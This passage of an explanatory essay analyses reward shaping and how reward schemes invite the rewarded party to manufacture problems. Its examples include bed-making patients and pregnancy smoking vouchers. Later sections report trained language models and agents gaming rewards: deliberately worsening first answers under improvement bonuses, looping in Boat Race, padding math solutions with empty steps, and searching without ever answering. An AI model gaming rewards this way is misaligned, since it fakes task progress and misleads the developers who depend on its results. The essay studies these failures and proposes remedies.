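The part in square brackets is the potential-based rule, which does not affect which policy is best. The remaining term, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), is a state reward, paid at each step in proportion to the score of the new state. For choosing a policy, a two-sided transition reward is therefore equivalent to a small, steady payment for good conditions. The earlier example, in which a hundredth of a token per step matched a token with an equal, certain fine, was one case of this.

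The table compares the rules for the three-state bed, which starts fully made. It leaves out effort.

| Rule | Leave the bed made for three steps | Strip it, put the sheets on and finish it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided transition: pays for rises in score | 0 | 1.71 |
| Two-sided transition: also charges for falls | 0 | −0.29 |
| Potential-based | −0.542 | −0.542 |
| State: pays a tenth of the new score each step | 0.542 | 0.252 |

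Leaving the bed alone is better than sabotage by 0.29 under both the two-sided rule and the state rule. The totals under these two rules differ by 0.542, but this difference is the same whatever the patient does. Under the one-sided rule, sabotage is better by 1.71.

The one-sided figure is also 2 more than the two-sided one, because the one-sided rule does not fine patients for stripping the bed. A one-sided transition reward is therefore equivalent to a state reward plus a bonus equal to the size of each decline. A hospital that uses a one-sided scheme gives patients the same incentive as if it offered them a token for stripping their beds, which no hospital would knowingly do.

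The distinction between rewarding a condition and rewarding a change therefore matters less than it first appears. The incentive to manufacture problems depends on whether the scheme fines decline at the same rate as it rewards improvement.

The equivalence concerns only which policy is best. A two-sided reward arrives as soon as the patient makes the bed, which may help learning, while the state reward comes in small amounts over a long time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* similarly compares two extra rewards in a locomotion task, one that gives the agent the score at every step and one that gives it the improvement in the score.

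With the plain two-sided rule, the payer doesn't need to know how patient people are. As long as a person's γ is below 1, the rule is equivalent to some positive reward for good conditions. But the γ in the potential-based rule must be the one the agent learns with, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. If designers put 0.9 in the formula and the agent uses 0.99, the mismatch lowers the agent's reward by 0.09 times the score of the new state at every step, which slightly penalizes good conditions.

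### When the task ends

Many tasks stop after a fixed time or when the agent reaches a goal, so the last term of the telescoping sum, γ^T Φ(s_T), doesn't vanish. An agent whose task ends in a high-scoring state keeps the extra reward it got for reaching that state, because no later penalty cancels it.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can lead an agent to the wrong goal. The agent starts in a state with a score of 0 and can go to one of two final states. The first gives no reward from the task but has a score of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a score of 10, so the agent should choose it. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

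Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. This doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could then be drawn to whichever final state follows a high-scoring one. Setting the final state's score to zero solves it by making the agent give back, on the last step, all the shaping reward it has gained. A state needs a score of zero only when the task stops there, and it can keep its usual score on attempts where the agent passes through it.

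Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for. A hospital that wants a made bed at the end of the morning is happy for the patient to keep the last token, but a designer who meant the scores only as hints would not want the patient to keep it.

The proof also assumes that the agent can't choose its starting state. If the hospital counts changes only from 6 a.m., a patient can strip the bed at 5:55 without a fine and earn a token for making it at 6.

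### When the scores change

A payer may want to change the scores as it learns more. Bahrpeyma lists many systems that change them during training, including one that uses a vision-language model to help update the potential.

Changing scores can give patients a new way to profit. Ignoring discounting, suppose a made bed has a score of 3 when the patient makes it and 1 the next day. If the patient gains 3 tokens for making the bed and loses only 1 for stripping it, doing both earns 2 tokens. A patient could repeat this by making the bed whenever the score was high and stripping it whenever the score was low.

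Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if each state's score is the one in force when the agent arrived there. The extra reward becomes

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in the two states. The amount the agent gains on arriving is then the amount it loses at the next step, so the telescoping sum works as before. In the example, a patient who stayed in the made state would lose 2 tokens when the score fell and the last 1 on stripping the bed.

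Devlin and Kudenko showed that an agent can settle on a policy while its scores are still changing, which some researchers had thought impossible. Their demonstrations used random scores that never settled.

The rule is easy to break by accident in modern systems, which store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma explains that if a program keeps the old score for the state the agent left but calculates a new one for the state it entered, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If the program recalculates both scores, each step follows the potential-based rule again, but the agent faces a slightly different reward after every update. The theorem doesn't cover whether learning stays stable when the reward keeps changing, and Bahrpeyma considers the question unresolved.

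### When the payer misses part of the decline

Ward attendants often miss declines that a computer would always detect if it could read the whole state. A computer system can miss them too if its scores come from a camera or another model.

If the score leaves out something, such as the mattress, damaging it brings no fine and repairing it earns no reward, so there is no incentive to break it in order to repair it. That incentive arises when the payer notices repairs more reliably than damage.

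Suppose staff use the two-sided rule for the three-state bed. The patient strips it, but staff see only a rumpled blanket and charge 1 token instead of 2. They then see the patient put the sheets on and finish the bed, and pay 1 token for each stage. The round trip is now worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71, so the patient again gains by stripping the bed. The average gain is also 0.71 if staff charge the full 2 tokens but notice only half of the strippings.

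The men at Draper relied on the same weakness when they skipped the time clock. Many schemes that look two-sided may therefore be closer to one-sided in practice. If half of the strippings go unnoticed, the fine would have to exceed 3.42 tokens to remove the profit. Larger fines make patients more likely to fall into debt and lose access to the rewards, as Doty and colleagues' residents did.

Staff can do better by paying for improvement over the last score they recorded, regardless of how the bed looked just before the repair. If they recorded a fall from 2 to 1, the patient earns nothing for bringing the bed back up to 1 and one token for finishing it. With the fine for the recorded fall, the round trip totals −1 + 0.81 = −0.19. If staff miss the stripping and next check after the bed is made again, they record 2 both times and the patient earns nothing.

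This works because the sum telescopes for any series of recorded scores, even inaccurate ones, provided each payment starts from the score where the previous one ended. The drawback is that patients who repair damage that somebody else did and staff never recorded earn nothing for a complete repair and lose tokens for an incomplete one.

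## Starting points that the paid party can lower

A two-sided transition reward doesn't cover anything that happens before the payer starts counting, so the patient who stripped the bed at 5:55 could still profit. The same can happen with any reward for improving on a starting point. Suppose a hospital scores each patient's room from 0 to 10 for tidiness. Over the next month, it pays a token for every point gained and charges one for every point lost. A patient whose room normally scores 6 tidies it to 8 and earns 2 tokens. If the patient lets the room slide to 3 before the first inspection, tidying it to 8 earns 5 tokens. The charges during the month don't prevent this, because the total depends only on the first and last scores.

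Unlike stripping and remaking a bed all day, this trick works only once, and it can't earn this patient more than 6 extra tokens because the score can't go below 0. But it can be repeated if the payer sets a new starting point after a period without measurement. For example, a school that tests pupils in September and June and pays teachers for the difference doesn't count changes over the summer. The school could include the summer by starting from the previous June's score, but teachers would then earn less if their pupils forgot material over the holidays.

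To lower its starting point, the paid party also has to know about the reward before the first measurement. A payer can therefore measure first and announce the scheme afterwards, but this only works the first time.

### Rewarding staff for patients' improvement

The person who earns the reward may not be the one whose condition gets worse. Pomerleau, Bobrove and Smith (1973), in *Rewarding Psychiatric Aides for the Behavioral Improvement of Assigned Patients*, tried to encourage aides to help their patients by giving the aides figures on how the patients were doing, cash awards and different kinds of supervision. They measured many patient behaviours.

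Cash payments to aides were associated with more appropriate behaviour by patients when the payments depended on that behaviour, and had little effect otherwise. Direct supervision of the aides' dealings with patients was also associated with improvement, but compulsory consultations about the patients were not. Giving aides figures on their patients' improvement increased appropriate behaviour, so a hospital might get some of the benefit without offering money that aides could try to game.

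An aide can lower the starting point unusually easily, by neglecting a patient during the first week of measurement. In the earlier formula, d was the effort and distaste involved in causing a decline. Here d could even be negative, because neglect is less work than care. The neglect would harm the patient. Conscience and supervision might still prevent it, and an aide may have little influence over a severely ill patient's behaviour.

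Pomerleau and colleagues' summary of their results doesn't mention any aide doing this, but such a short summary probably wouldn't include it. They report that patients' behaviour deteriorated when the programme ended. If a hospital restarted such a scheme with a new starting point, it would pay aides for restoring improvements their patients had already made, even if no aide had planned it.

### Beating one's own recent performance

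Some schemes keep updating the starting point. A percentile schedule rewards a person for doing better than a set share of their own recent attempts. Galbicka (1994), in *Shaping in the 21st Century*, recommends these schedules for applied work after two decades of laboratory use, because they turn a trainer's judgement about when to require more into a rule. Different trainers can then apply the same rule while still adapting the requirement to each person.

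The rule ranks the last m attempts from worst to best and rewards a new attempt if it beats the one at rank k, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

and w is the share of attempts that the trainer wants to reward. With m = 9 and w = 0.5, k is 5, so a pupil has to beat the median of the last nine attempts. If the pupil's performance varies at random around a steady level, this happens half the time.

A pupil earns a reward half the time, whatever their usual level. One who works for around 3 minutes at a stretch earns as many rewards as one who works for around 9, so there is no lasting reward for being good. The table compares three extreme patterns, each after it has been going for a while, for a pupil who can work for at most 10 minutes.

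| Pattern | Rewards in 10 sessions if the pupil must beat the median | Rewards if matching it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 minutes | 0 | 10 |
| Always 2 minutes | 0 | 10 |
| Alternating 2 and 10 minutes | 5 | 5 |

If pupils have to beat their own median to earn a reward, a pupil who always does as well as possible earns nothing, while one who slacks off every other session earns five rewards for fixing a problem they created. Rewarding pupils for matching the median as well removes the reason to alternate, but then a pupil who never does more than 2 minutes also earns the full reward.

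In *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin used the method to lengthen the time four students spent on schoolwork. It worked best when the criterion was based on 20 observations. A record this long also makes a slump less attractive, since a student would have to do badly in about half of those observations before the median fell. It doesn't discourage alternating between good and poor work, because half the record is then always poor. The experiment tested whether the method worked and how many observations to use, so it provides little evidence about whether students would exploit it.

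A fixed goal avoids this problem because people can't lower it by doing less beforehand. *The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial*, the plan for a randomised trial with inactive, overweight adults, contrasts goals that adapt to the individual with traditional ones such as 10,000 steps a day for everyone. But a person who walks 3,000 steps a day may see no chance of reaching 10,000, and a person who already walks 11,000 gets paid without improving.

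### Pretending to smoke and continuing to smoke

People could easily exploit the starting point in schemes that pay pregnant women to stop smoking, because only smokers can join. Ierfino, Mantzari and colleagues (2015), in *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in pregnancy*, looked for such exploitation at a hospital in Chesterfield, England. Participants could attend up to 32 visits between early pregnancy and six months after the birth. They received a shopping voucher each time they reported not smoking and passed a breath test. The first voucher was worth £8 and each later one £1 more, up to a total of £752. A woman who failed a test got nothing that day, and her voucher value dropped back to £8 until she had passed twice in a row.

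The scheme therefore penalised relapses but didn't penalise anyone for smoking at the start. A woman could take advantage of this by falsely reporting that she smoked or by actually smoking, and a test may catch only the false report.

| Before joining | Type of gaming | Would the urine test at enrolment reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A non-smoker has a cigarette shortly before the first breath test | False report of a problem | Probably |
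| A smoker who would have quit puts it off until she has joined | Real problem, prolonged | No |
| A woman who had already quit starts again | Real problem, manufactured | No |

The breath test measures carbon monoxide, which shows only whether someone has smoked in the past few hours. The urine test detects cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine and which lasts longer. All the urine tests at enrolment indicated smoking, so Ierfino and colleagues found no false claims to smoke among the 239 women who joined. A true rate of up to about 1.2% could still produce no cases in a group of that size. Women did have the opportunity to make false claims, because local newspapers, radio and television had publicised the scheme and advice on fooling breath tests was available online.

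Some women faked an improvement without making anything worse. Saliva tests, given without a reminder beforehand, showed that 10 of the 239 women (4%) had claimed a voucher at least once while still smoking. Ierfino and colleagues estimate that £2,649 to £3,607 of the £37,490 the scheme paid out went to women who were still smoking.

The evidence on delayed quitting is weaker. During the study, 21% of women were recorded as smokers at their first hospital visit, compared with 18% in the same period of each of the two previous years. If delayed quitting explained the whole increase, nearly 80 women would have delayed. But the hospital had just started giving every pregnant woman a breath test, which would identify smokers who denied smoking. Ierfino and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation. A comparison with a hospital that introduced the breath tests without the vouchers could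 have distinguished between the two explanations.

A larger trial of vouchers doesn't settle the question either. *Effect of financial voucher incentives provided with UK stop smoking services* describes how 944 pregnant women who reported smoking received the usual support, either alone or with up to £400 in vouchers. Researchers can measure how well the vouchers work by comparing the two groups. But every woman had reported smoking before the trial assigned her to a group, so women who had exaggerated their smoking or delayed quitting should be about equally common in both.

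Paying every pregnant woman for not smoking would remove the reason to start or keep smoking in order to join the scheme, but it would cost far more. At Chesterfield, 2,356 women didn't smoke at their first visit, and giving each of them the full £752 would have cost about £1.8 million, or 47 times what the scheme paid out.

### A bonus for correcting a first answer

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models to correct their own mistakes. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method. The Gemini models trained with it are long out of date, but its reward raises a general issue.

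The model answers a problem, reads an instruction warning that there might be an error, and answers again. The instruction doesn't reveal whether the first answer was right. During training, a program checks both answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong. The reward for the first answer is r₁, and the reward for the second is r₂.

Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right on its first attempt at MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on its second, because it made many more correct answers wrong than it corrected. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but not the difference between them. The model learned to give a good first answer and then keep it unchanged, which earned as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct errors would have.

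Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second attempt, with α = 10 in their main runs. Changing a wrong answer to a right one earned 10 extra points, and changing a right answer to a wrong one lost 10. The bonus does not penalize a wrong first answer, because there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

Whether a deliberate first mistake pays depends on how much credit the first attempt gets for what happens later. With a discount factor of γ, its total is

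r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)]

If the second attempt always succeeds, a correct first answer earns 1 + γ and a wrong one earns γ(1 + α). The wrong answer therefore earns more when γα is greater than 1.

| Setting | Right, then right | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs: α = 10, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra test: α = 1, γ = 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Hypothetical: α = 10, γ = 0.8 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| The same, with αr₁ added for the first attempt | 11.8 | 8.8 |

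In the main runs γ was 0, so the first attempt got no credit for later gains and a wrong answer could only lose reward. In the extra test γα was 0.8, also below the threshold, and the model again learned to leave its first answer alone. Kumar and colleagues don't report a run above the threshold.

In the hypothetical setting, a model that could answer correctly both times would still earn more reward by failing the first attempt if it then succeeded on the second more than about 20% of the time.

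The last row shows how adding αr₁ to the reward for the first attempt removes the incentive. This treats the blank page before the first attempt as a wrong answer, so the model receives the improvement bonus if its first answer is correct. A correct first answer then earns 1 + α(1 − γ) more than a deliberate mistake, which is positive for any discount factor. The change extends the two-sided rule back to a starting point that the model can't change.

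### What happened to first attempts

If SCoRe had taught the model to fail first, its first answers should have got worse. The results give little sign of this.

| Test | First attempt before | First attempt after | Second attempt before | Second attempt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.6% | 60.0% | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 53.7% | 52.4% | 56.7% | 64.6% |

HumanEval has 164 problems, so the drop in the first-attempt score there is about two problems. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version for MATH without the bonus. It got the same 60.0% at the first attempt but only 62.6% at the second, so the bonus seems to have helped correction without harming first answers. Training for a single attempt gave a slightly better first score of 61.8%, but that model didn't also have to learn correction.

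With γ = 0, the bonus just gives the second answer more weight. r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second answer, so subtracting αr₁ lowers the reward for every possible second answer equally. Getting the second answer right adds 11 to the reward instead of 1. On average, the comparison with the first answer doesn't change what training favours.

### A successor in which first answers got worse

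Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, do report the problem. They tried SCoRe with a much smaller model, but training collapsed. Part of SCoRe's training penalises the model for changing how it writes first answers. Small models usually repeat their first answer almost word for word when they try again, so Cho and colleagues think this penalty also stopped the second answer from improving.

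They developed a method called CoCoS, which gives both attempts credit for a single combined reward:

(r₂ − r₁) + g·r₁

Cho and colleagues call g a discount factor, but here it sets how much a correct first answer counts. Their reward is the share of tests a program passes, which is simplified in the table to right or wrong.

| Answers | g = 0 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
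| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |

With g = 0, training increased the difference between the two rewards, "often by deliberately decreasing" the first one. "Deliberately" may suggest more planning than there was, since trial and error would be enough to produce this. The result is still good evidence of a manufactured problem, because Cho and colleagues varied the weight in the reward and saw first answers get worse under the rule that rewarded only improvement. None of the hospital or litter studies made such a direct comparison.

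They chose g = 0.5 for the final method. At that value, a wrong answer followed by a right one still earns twice as much as two right answers, as the table shows. Even so, first attempts improved. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the three models they trained went from 9.0%, 10.4% and 16.6% correct to 45.0%, 57.2% and 48.2%. The starting figures are misleadingly low because preparatory training had hurt the models' scores, but the final scores were also higher than those of the original models, which got 43.8%, 27.6% and 46.4% when shown three examples.

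The likely reason is that these models were poor at recovering from mistakes. After training, the first of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, corrected about 20% of its wrong answers on MBPP and kept 96% of its right ones. At those rates, a right first answer earns an average of 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 with g = 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0.20. With g = 0, a right first answer earns at most 0, so the reward does nothing to keep first answers accurate. A model that was better at repairing its own deliberate mistakes might still learn to make them with g = 0.5. Setting g to 1 removes the incentive to make deliberate mistakes, but Cho and colleagues found that the model then failed to learn self-correction.

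First answers can get worse even when training doesn't reward failure. Cho and colleagues trained another version of Qwen only on second attempts, with the first answers fixed in advance. Its first-attempt accuracy on ODEX, another programming test, fell from 21.2% to 10.9%. Changing its first answers could not have increased its reward, so the drop was probably a side effect of training the same network for a different task.

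Other developers avoid the improvement bonus. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems, check their own solutions and try again if necessary. In one version, each solution and each check earned 1 if correct and −1 if not. Each step received credit only for its own score, so a wrong first solution lost reward. In another version, only the final solution counted, so an early mistake neither lost nor gained reward.

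### References that the paid party cannot move

Whoever gives the reward can also supply the starting point. Kumar and colleagues tested their programming model on faulty programs written by a different model, PaLM 2. After training, their model repaired 60.6% of the programs, up from 47.3% before. A model rewarded for repairing programs that another model wrote can't increase its reward by writing worse ones first.

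The drawback is that models may not learn to correct their own mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model to imitate pairs of wrong and corrected answers. It did nearly as well on PaLM 2's programs, repairing 59.8%, but when it revised its own answers on HumanEval, the second answers were slightly worse than the first. This is why SCoRe trains a model on mistakes it has just made, even though that lets the model influence its own starting point.

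Fixed tests are another kind of outside reference. If a developer chooses the tests before a coding task begins and rewards the number that pass at the end, a model gains nothing by adding a bug and then removing it. But fixed tests aren't enough by themselves. Cho and colleagues used them throughout, and the model's first answers still got worse when the reward depended only on how many more tests its second attempt passed than its first.

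In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors over several attempts. They compared each correct attempt with a fixed, working program supplied with the task. The score was 0.3 plus the speedup, which is the supplied program's running time divided by the new program's. If the supplied program takes 10 milliseconds and the model's final version takes 5, the speedup is 2, however slow the first draft was. If the reward instead compared the final version with the first draft, a 50-millisecond draft would raise the apparent speedup to 10.

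Each attempt also got credit for the scores of later ones, with a discount factor of 0.4. A poor draft can therefore earn reward if it makes later programs faster than they would otherwise have been. Of the reward formulas Baronio and colleagues compared, this one gave weaker first attempts but the best results over eight attempts. The final model produced a correct program for 82% of tasks, up from 56%, and its average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10.

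The model also must not be able to change the reference program, because slowing that program down would raise the score just as writing a faster one would. Baronio and colleagues don't describe models doing this, but they did find models copying the reference program instead of writing their own, and they added strict checks to prevent it. Copying earns reward without the work of writing a faster program, but it doesn't change the starting point.

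## Loops and padding in trained agents

An agent that acts for hundreds of steps can repeatedly create a problem and fix it, like the patient who strips and remakes the bed all morning, whereas a language model that gets two attempts can do so only once. Researchers have seen such loops in trained agents since the 1990s. Other agents have learned to add useless steps or avoid finishing the task, which can earn just as much reward without making anything worse.

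### Early loops

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer.

This case meets all six premises of the round-trip argument. The cyclist earned reward each time it got closer to the goal, was not penalized for riding away, and was free to turn round. It could earn reward again for covering the same ground, and it could discover this by trial and error. Riding away from the goal makes things worse by the designers' own measure, so this was a manufactured problem.

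Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give a simplified version with numbers. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, moving forward and then back earns a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1. The example has no discounting, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough earns more than one that rides to the goal.

With discounting, the best choice depends on the discount factor γ. If the goal is four moves away and the last move earns the 100, then with γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth 50.8 and riding to the goal is worth 103.0. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth 500.8 and the goal 105.7. Heavier discounting discourages looping more effectively here than in the bed example, because an agent that loops here gives up a large reward for finishing.

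Another early case is a simulated football player that earned reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible. Each touch earned more reward, and moving slightly away between touches had almost no drawback. This was padding, because losing contact for a moment did not harm the team, so regaining it was an improvement only under the reward rule. Under the rule that Ng and colleagues proposed, the player would have lost the reward for making contact when it moved away.

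OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles instead of finishing the course. The targets it hit reappeared by themselves, so it didn't have to undo anything to score again. The agent resembles the patient who waits for somebody else to rumple the bed. OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate some of its runs, or training it on many similar games so it would learn that the goal of a race is to finish.

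### Two ways to earn the same reward

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues turned this kind of failure into a small test called Boat Race, one of their AI Safety Gridworlds. A boat moves around a ring of eight cells, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward, and entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow adds 3. The designers want the boat to complete laps.

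A lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Stepping onto an arrow cell and back off takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1, so repeating it for eight moves also earns 4. Both policies give rewards in the order +2, −1, +2, −1, so their returns are equal for any discount factor. Each earns 25 in 50 moves.

The rule is one-sided, since backing off an arrow is penalized no more than any other move. The loop still has no advantage over a lap, because there is always another arrow ahead. Similarly, a child in a yard full of litter gains nothing by dropping more. A penalty of 3 for backing off an arrow would break the tie, because the boat would then lose 2 every two moves in the loop but still earn 4 for a lap.

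### Language models in Boat Race

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented Boat Race as a grid of text characters to four language models from 2025. The prompt identified the boat and listed the possible moves, but did not mention the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 moves. Çağatan and Zhao recorded the reward and a hidden score for progress around the track.

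| Model | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned close to the maximum of 25. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop in the episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it carried on.

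A boat that looped from the start would have earned about 25, the same as one that steadily completed laps, so GPT-5-mini's lower average doesn't show that looping earns less. In that episode, the loop began only after move 36. At 3 per arrow and −1 per move, an average of 9.43 means about 20 rewarded entries in 50 moves, while steady looping or steady laps would give 25 entries. GPT-5-mini must have spent many of its moves doing neither.

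It is also doubtful that these models were pursuing the reward, since nobody had explained it to them. Qwen3-235B-Instruct earned about 45 less reward than a steady loop would have, though Çağatan and Zhao call its behaviour a clear exploit. When they told it to complete laps, its reward rose to 6.82 and its hidden score to 21.96. The model seems more likely to have been confused about the task.

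Their training experiments are better evidence, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model tried the same starting position several times, and training favoured the attempts that earned more than the others. The models did very badly before training. All four learned to step back and forth on a single arrow. The two largest earned a reward of about 22 per episode, but their hidden scores ended near 0.

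This is a manufactured problem, since the boats learned to give up progress that they could earn reward for regaining. The earlier arithmetic showed when sabotage earns more than the alternatives. Here sabotage earned the same reward as the alternatives, and the models learned it because it was easier to find.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to poor exploration, because the models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap. This explains why they started looping, but a full lap would have earned no more under the original rewards, so even a model that tried one would have had no reason to switch. A standard bonus for varied behaviour made no difference, and one ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. Changing the reward for backing off an arrow would be a more direct remedy.

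### Padding a mathematical solution

A language model solving a mathematics problem can always add another line, though it can't erase one and write it again. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a model learns to add lines when developers reward every step.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a process reward model that scored each step between 0 and 1. In the reward model's training data, a step counted as correct if any of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. This standard tends to count padding as correct, because a step that adds nothing usually leaves the problem as solvable as before.

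In one example, the trained model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve" as separate steps, which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The total reward was 146.42.

In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a correct final answer earned only 5. Six empty steps scoring 0.9 each would earn more (5.4), as would 42 steps scoring 0.12 each (5.04). The table shows how this affected accuracy on the MATH problems, along with two remedies explained below.

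| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer and step scores with both | 31.44% |

The figure of 11.16% comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because the model got even worse after that.

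In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also report that rewarding only outcomes can work better than rewarding steps in this kind of training. They suggest that step scores are noisier, perhaps because developers have too few labelled steps. More accurate scores would stop a model earning reward for emojis, but it would still have some incentive to pad, because a process reward model that judges correctness should give a high score to a true but irrelevant statement.

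The raw step scores work like a state reward given at every step, and the language model controls the number of steps. A hospital that pays for each hour a bed stays made wants the bed to stay made, but a solution is no better for staying correct over 200 lines.

Some simple remedies for padding don't reliably work. Gao and colleagues added repetitive steps to correct solutions and compared the total rewards. The padded version could still earn a higher total when they subtracted a fixed amount per step or adjusted the reward for length. For instance, if they subtract 0.5 per step, an empty step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.4 to the total.

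### The Clip and Delta rules

Clip removes the reward for good steps and keeps a penalty for bad ones. The developer chooses a threshold η, and a step with score p earns

min(p − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step scoring 0.95 earns nothing and one scoring 0.12 loses 0.68. Adding steps can therefore never raise the total.

Delta subtracts scores from each other. If a solution has K steps and step k has score p_k, the rewards are:

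- p_k − p_(k+1) for each step before the second-to-last
- p_(K−1) for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, because the reward for a correct answer already covers it

Each step earns its own score minus the score of the *next* step. This is the opposite direction from a reward for improvement, and a step actually loses reward if a better one follows it. For four steps scoring 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is

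(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.8) + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9

Everything cancels except the score of the first step. No score is above 1, so the step rewards cannot add up to more than 1, however long the solution is. The next table shows what happens if the model inserts two empty steps scoring 0.95 before the last one.

| Rule | Original four steps | With two empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 3.0 | 4.9 |
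| Clip, with η = 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The direction of the subtraction affects what the model learns. Delta subtracts a step's score, p_k, from the reward for the step before it. Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, which under Delta equals its own score p_k plus any reward for the final answer. A good step therefore keeps its full credit.

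If the developers instead rewarded improvement, p_k − p_(k−1), the rewards from step k onwards would add up to the last score minus p_(k−1), and p_(k−1) is already fixed when the model writes step k. The score of step k would cancel out unless it was the last step, so the model would get no separate credit for writing that step well.

Delta stops a model from building up a large total reward by writing many easy steps, but it doesn't stop the model from choosing an easy step that scores 0.95 over a useful one that scores 0.8.

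Delta prevented the damage but added little to accuracy. It beat rewarding only the correct answer by 0.1 percentage points, or about five of the 5,000 test problems. A model trained with both rules solved about 43 more problems than one rewarded only for the correct answer.

### Credit for a good start

Another way to reward partial progress is to give credit for everything an agent did before its first mistake. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this on three tasks. A language model read each failed attempt and identified the first wrong turn. The turns before it earned credit, with the earliest earning the most.

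| Task | What the agent has to do | Result compared with training without this credit |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text-based game | Success rose by 3.2 points |
| WebShop | Find and buy a suitable product on a simulated website | Task score fell by 42 points |
| Search-R1 | Look up facts and then answer a question | Success fell to 0% |

In Search-R1, where searching earned credit but answering did not, 96% of the attempts ended without an answer. Such an attempt has failed, but if it contains no identifiable mistake, every search in it can still earn credit. WebShop had a similar problem because agents could earn credit for browsing without buying anything. This way of giving credit worked better for household chores because they follow a fixed order, so a correct beginning is usually part of the solution.

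Chen and colleagues ran these tests under earlier protocols and present them as motivation for their main method, so the effect sizes are only a rough guide. The main method breaks a task into conditions, such as finding a cup, picking it up and putting it on the right shelf. Its score is the share of conditions the agent has met, with less weight for those that depend on an uncorrected mistake. The reward for each step is the change in this score, so it can be negative. In one recorded attempt, an agent lost 0.3 by leaving the page for a suitable lamp, then gained 0.3 by returning.

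This two-sided reward did not solve the problem in Search-R1. When Chen and colleagues used it without any extra reward for answering, accuracy peaked early in training at about 37%. Later the agent made three searches for every validation question and got none right. If a question requires two facts and an answer, an agent that finds both facts meets two of the three conditions and keeps the reward for them even if it never answers.

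### Never finishing compared with manufacturing a problem

An agent that searches forever leaves the question unanswered but doesn't create a problem or make anything worse. It is more like the hypothetical AI therapist that keeps patients partway to a cure, because in both cases solving the problem would end the rewards.

The arithmetic is different too. Suppose an agent on its last turn can either search again for a credit of b or give an answer, which earns R if it is correct. If the chance of being correct is p, answering is worthwhile only when

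pR > b

The agent therefore has the least reason to answer when a question is hard. Unlike this condition, sabotage depends on how much the agent loses by causing a decline.

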